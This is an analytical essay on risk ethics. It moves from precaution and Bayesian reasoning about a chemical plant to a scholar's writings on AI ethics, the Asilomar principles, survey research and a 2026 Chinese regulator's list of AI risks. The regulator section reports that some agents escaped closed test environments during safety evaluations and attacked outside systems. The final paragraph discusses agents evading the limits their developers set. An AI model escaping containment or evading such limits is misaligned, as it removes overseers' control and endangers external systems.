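Precaution and Bayesian calculation can lead to the same action. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit and reliably shows, before any further damage, whether the design is defective. After one leak, the engineer should expect to lose 4.6 units by staying open, 10 by closing, and 1.9 by inspecting and then closing only if there is a defect. The resident's figures are 35.7, 10 and 8.1. Both should choose the inspection, even though the engineer thinks a defect is unlikely and the resident thinks it is probable, and much of their disagreement over closure came from leaving this option out.

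They differ before the first leak. At 1%, the engineer expects to lose 0.5 units by leaving the plant alone and 1.1 by inspecting it, so the calculation is against inspection. A supporter of precaution might still insist on inspection, given reasonable grounds for fearing serious harm. Wang reports that, where the harm could be catastrophic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would go further and take special measures against the worst case.

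The precautionary principle requires only "reasonable grounds" for thinking a danger plausible, and we can often have these without being able to say whether its chance is 1% or 20%. A Bayesian will answer that this is still a judgement of probability. That is partly right, because nobody takes precautions against every harm they can imagine. The principle is harder to apply when precaution is itself dangerous. If the plant makes chlorine for drinking water, closing it could also do serious harm by leaving water untreated. Wang considers the weak versions of the principle limited in their effect and favours stronger ones, but a government that applied the principle more strictly to this plant would also have to give more weight to the danger of untreated water.

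A definition from a UNESCO commission is closer to the ethics of decision that Yan wants. As Wang explains, it calls for action when an activity may cause "morally unacceptable" harm that is scientifically possible but uncertain. Such harm includes damage that is unfair to present or future generations or imposed without full regard for the human rights of those affected. The plant's neighbours could appeal to this definition at 9% as well as at 91%, and the operator could not answer them by showing that staying open is cheaper.

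## From engineering risk to artificial intelligence, 2018 onwards

Two years after her paper on engineering risk, Yan began to publish on artificial intelligence. Yan and Ma argued in 2018 that AI promotes social development but, as a disruptive technology, may also widen the gap between rich and poor and pollute the environment. They named two ethical problems, conflicts over responsibility and what they called the "social enlargement" of risk. As remedies, they proposed rules for those who design and use intelligent machines, a professional ethics for people who work in AI, and better laws.

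Unlike a leak at a chemical plant, the wider gap between rich and poor could come from AI that works as its designers intended, if its owners gain and the workers it replaces lose. Engineers would then have no accident to prevent and no failure records to study. A calculation of total expected harm could miss the problem, because the owners' gains might exceed the workers' losses.

The conflicts over responsibility are easier to relate to engineering. Zhang, Zhou and Zheng (2025), in *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, note that developers, manufacturers, dealers and users all have a part in what an AI system does. They cite accidents involving Tesla and Uber cars with low levels of automation, after which courts in China and abroad had trouble deciding who was responsible. A dam also has many makers, but these cars differ from a dam because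 they make driving decisions that their owners might have made differently.

### The Asilomar principles

Yan and Ma list the Asilomar AI Principles among their keywords. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published these 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. They cover research, ethics and the longer-term prospect of much more capable AI. Under one principle, designers and builders of advanced AI bear some moral responsibility for how people use and misuse it. Under others, developers should make systems safe, let humans choose which decisions to delegate to AI, and spread the economic benefits widely.

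The summary of Yan and Ma's argument does not mention the Asilomar principles, but the argument and the principles overlap considerably. Both hold designers responsible. The principle of shared prosperity is relevant to the gap between rich and poor, though no principle deals specifically with pollution. Yan and Ma also want rules for users, and they want laws, whereas the Asilomar principles are voluntary.

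The principles also call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their "expected impact". Expected impact is close to expected harm and, as with a new type of chemical plant, there are no records from which to take the probability. Yan and Ma's summary mentions neither catastrophe nor probability.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, count the Asilomar principles among the many "industry-driven" principles of the past decade and use lessons from biotechnology to explain their limits. The comparison is apt because biologists had also met at Asilomar, in 1975, to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. For Yan, the difficulty is that participants at an expert conference agreed on the principles, whereas her 2016 paper gave the people who bear a risk more of a voice.

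### Two meanings of "social enlargement"

Yan and Ma's phrase 风险的社会扩大, "the social enlargement of risk", could refer to an established theory. In 1988 the American geographer Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and others proposed that society can amplify a risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of a hazard, and any of them can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. People act on the version they hear, and their actions have further effects.

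Suppose an AI program in a hospital misses a tumour on one scan. Newspapers report it, patients elsewhere refuse scans, and doctors find some of their cancers too late. The reaction has then harmed many more patients than the program did, and those harms are real even though fear caused them. Amplification can also work in reverse, when people hear so little about a danger that they neglect it.

The phrase could also mean that the harm itself spreads through society. Software can easily spread harm because every copy has the same fault. If 500 hospitals use the same program, it may miss the same kind of tumour in all of them, and this could go on for years without anybody becoming afraid.

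The first meaning would extend Yan's earlier thesis, since people's judgement of a risk would affect how much harm occurs. The second does not involve perception. The wording slightly favours the second, because the usual Chinese name for Kasperson's theory, 风险的社会放大, ends with a word meaning "magnify", while Yan and Ma use a word closer to "expand". The remedies in the 2018 summary also suggest the second meaning. Rules for designers can stop a fault from spreading, but a frightened public needs honest information, and the summary does not list communication as a remedy. This evidence is not conclusive, because the two Chinese phrases differ by only one character and Yan, who had written about risk perception, may well have known the theory.

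### From the effects of AI to its design

Yan's later work pays more attention to how people design AI systems. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 paper of hers on the moral implications of AI design for its discussion of "value-sensitive design", an approach that the American scholar Batya Friedman developed in the 1990s. Friedman wanted designers to build ethical values into a technology from the start. Designers using her method identify the values at stake, find out what the people affected care about, and examine whether the technology supports those values. Friedman's method thus gives the public a part in design, much as Yan's 2016 paper gave it a part in judging projects.

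In *Exploration of Distributed Pathways for AI Value Alignment*, Yan (2024) turns to the problem of keeping AI agents in line with human values. She argues that alignment is needed partly because the agents are autonomous, uncertain and risky, and partly because human rationality is limited. Presumably she means that people cannot foresee every situation an agent will meet and so cannot give it complete instructions.

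Yan thinks alignment requires balancing ethical consensus against diverse values, abstract rules against particular uses, and humanity's ultimate goals against short-term ones. A rule requiring transparency, for example, needs adapting to its use. A bank should be able to tell a customer why its program refused a loan, but explaining its fraud detector as fully would help fraudsters. Yan proposes basic moral standards for developers and limits on what they may design, so that agents do not harm human values and rights.

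This leaves more room for disagreement than the 2016 aim to "eliminate or reduce" differences in perception. People who accept the same minimum can still want different things above it, but they may also disagree about the minimum. Zhang and colleagues observe that some societies give more weight to privacy and others to public safety, so a surveillance system acceptable in one might cross a moral limit in another. Yan's summary does not include a way to settle such a dispute.

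| | Engineering, 2016 | AI, 2018 | AI agents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Features of the hazard and the judgements of those who perceive it | A disruptive technology | Autonomous and uncertain agents, and limited human rationality |
| Main disagreement | Parties perceive the same risk differently | Responsibilities conflict | People hold different values |
| Duties of makers | Responsibility of engineers | Rules and professional ethics | Moral standards and limits on design |
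| Other remedies | Communication, and ethics in social stability assessment | Rules for users, and law | Balancing consensus with diverse values |

Some of the 2016 framework reappears in the writings on AI. All three papers assign duties to those who make a technology, but this is weak evidence that they build on the framework, because the Asilomar principles and much other work on AI ethics do the same. A closer connection is that Yan treated unpredictability and uncontrollability as objective features of engineering risk, and now describes AI agents as uncertain and autonomous. Limited rationality also recalls the "cognitive strategies" of 2016, but it now explains why people need alignment rather than why they disagree about a risk.

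The writings on AI no longer include the most distinctive part of the 2016 paper, its explanation of why people perceive the same risk differently. Someone who thought risk was entirely objective could accept every remedy Yan and Ma propose, as well as the 2024 limits on design. The writings on AI therefore share themes with the earlier framework, but their conclusions do not depend on it.

### Do people judge AI as the 2016 account would predict?

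Yan's earlier account might still be true of AI even if she no longer relies on it. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence from a 2023 online survey of 1,052 people. A state-funded project on responsible AI supported both this survey and Yan's 2024 papers.

The participants rated nine values, including transparency, fairness and job security, out of 5. They also rated how widespread, important and lasting the values of AI were. Zhang and colleagues used these three ratings to measure each person's overall "value sensitivity", or ability to notice the ethical side of a technology. They then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each of the nine ratings was linked to this sensitivity. Transparency had the strongest link, followed by fairness, job security and responsibility. Information security and environmental protection had no significant link.

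Zhang and colleagues conclude that the public is not yet much concerned about the last two, but the model does not show this. If nearly everyone rated information security highly, the link would be weak despite widespread concern, because the ratings would differ little between more and less sensitive participants. The average ratings of all nine values were close together, between 3.48 and 3.79. The survey is therefore poor evidence that people overlook the pollution that worried Yan and Ma.

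The differences between groups bear more directly on Yan's account:

| Characteristic | Result for overall value sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Age | Higher at 17 or under and at 56 or over than in between |
| Education | Higher among the better educated, and highest among postgraduates |
| Gender | No significant difference |
| Occupation | No significant difference between people with and without AI-related jobs |

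The result for education fits Yan's view that knowledge affects how people see a risk. The result for occupation fits less well, because people who work with AI should know it better and find it more familiar, as the engineer does with the incinerator. But an AI-related job need not be technical, and a single overall score could hide differences between what developers and other people worry about. Value sensitivity also differs from risk perception, since two people can agree that transparency matters and disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

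Familiarity cannot easily explain the result for age either. Teenagers, unlike people over 56, have grown up with digital technology, yet both groups scored high. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the young care more about autonomy and justice and that the old have learned from living through great technological change. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them. It also relied partly on convenience samples and on participants recruiting others, so the pattern may not hold for the Chinese public as a whole.

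The link between education and sensitivity to ethical problems has some relevance to Yan's other 2024 paper, on teaching the ethics of science and technology, although its summary does not discuss risk. Yan wants this teaching to become lifelong and more personal. If education does make people more sensitive, teaching only university students would widen the gap between them and everyone else, while lifelong teaching might narrow it. But the survey found only a correlation, and people who stay in education longer may differ in other ways.

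In *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception When Adopting High-Risk and Low-Risk AI*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) classed self-driving cars as high-risk and recommendation algorithms as low-risk, and asked 406 people about both. Participants were cautious on the whole, but socioeconomic groups differed in how far they avoided or sought risk. The risks that mattered were concentrated for the cars and more scattered for the algorithms. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter safety and liability rules for self-driving cars and more public information about the risks of recommendation algorithms.

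This supports Yan's claim that perception depends both on the nature of a risk and on who is judging it. It also suggests that "AI" is too broad a category for questions about risk. A person who worries about crashes and one who worries about addictive videos could give AI the same score for different reasons. But Wei and colleagues studied adoption, and the resident beside the incinerator never chose to adopt it. The closest parallel in their study would be a pedestrian who must share the street with self-driving cars.

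### The regulator's list of 2026

On 1 September 2026, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, named five main risks from AI. 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* ("Cyberspace regulator: AI faces five main security risks"), a news report, gives them as follows:

- **Technical weakness:** AI reasoning is opaque, small changes in the input can cause errors, and biased data can lead to discrimination.
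- **New capabilities and extreme loss of control:** Advanced models make cyberattacks easier, and during safety evaluations some agents escaped their closed test environments and attacked real systems outside.
- **Rapidly changing uses:** AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and agents such as OpenClaw can run commands on a user's computer.
- **Misuse and social disruption:** AI can spread false information, make risky biological research easier and reduce demand for traditional labour.
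- **"Technological hegemony":** Some countries restrict exports, publish false test reports about other countries' models and spread their own values through training data.

The regulator's list has little in common with the one from 2018. They may overlap on inequality, since falling demand for labour could widen the gap between rich and poor, but the regulator did not name pollution, and Yan and Ma's summary does not mention loss of control. The lists differ partly because the regulator was speaking at a cybersecurity event. The technology had also changed, since agents became common only from 2025. Yan's 2024 concern with autonomous agents is closer to the regulator's second and third risks than anything in the 2018 summary is.

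The accusation about false test reports concerns who has the authority to define a risk. Dong (2025) takes up a similar theme in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, arguing that narratives construct AI risk and that the apparent consensus at international conferences hides a paradox. Narratives may well affect which dangers governments take seriously, but whether an agent left its test environment is a matter of fact that computer logs can help settle. People with the same logs can still disagree about how alarming the escape was and whether to withdraw the model. Yan's 2016 thesis fits AI well if it separates the event from these judgements.

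Her remedies are harder to apply to artificial intelligence. The incinerator's engineer can shut down the furnace, but developers may have no such control over an AI agent that evades the limits they set. They may also be less able to explain the danger. Zhang and colleagues distinguish algorithms that companies keep secret from algorithms that even their designers do not fully understand. A law requiring companies to disclose their secrets cannot give them an understanding they lack. In that case, honest communication would include telling users that the developers do not fully know how the system reaches its results.
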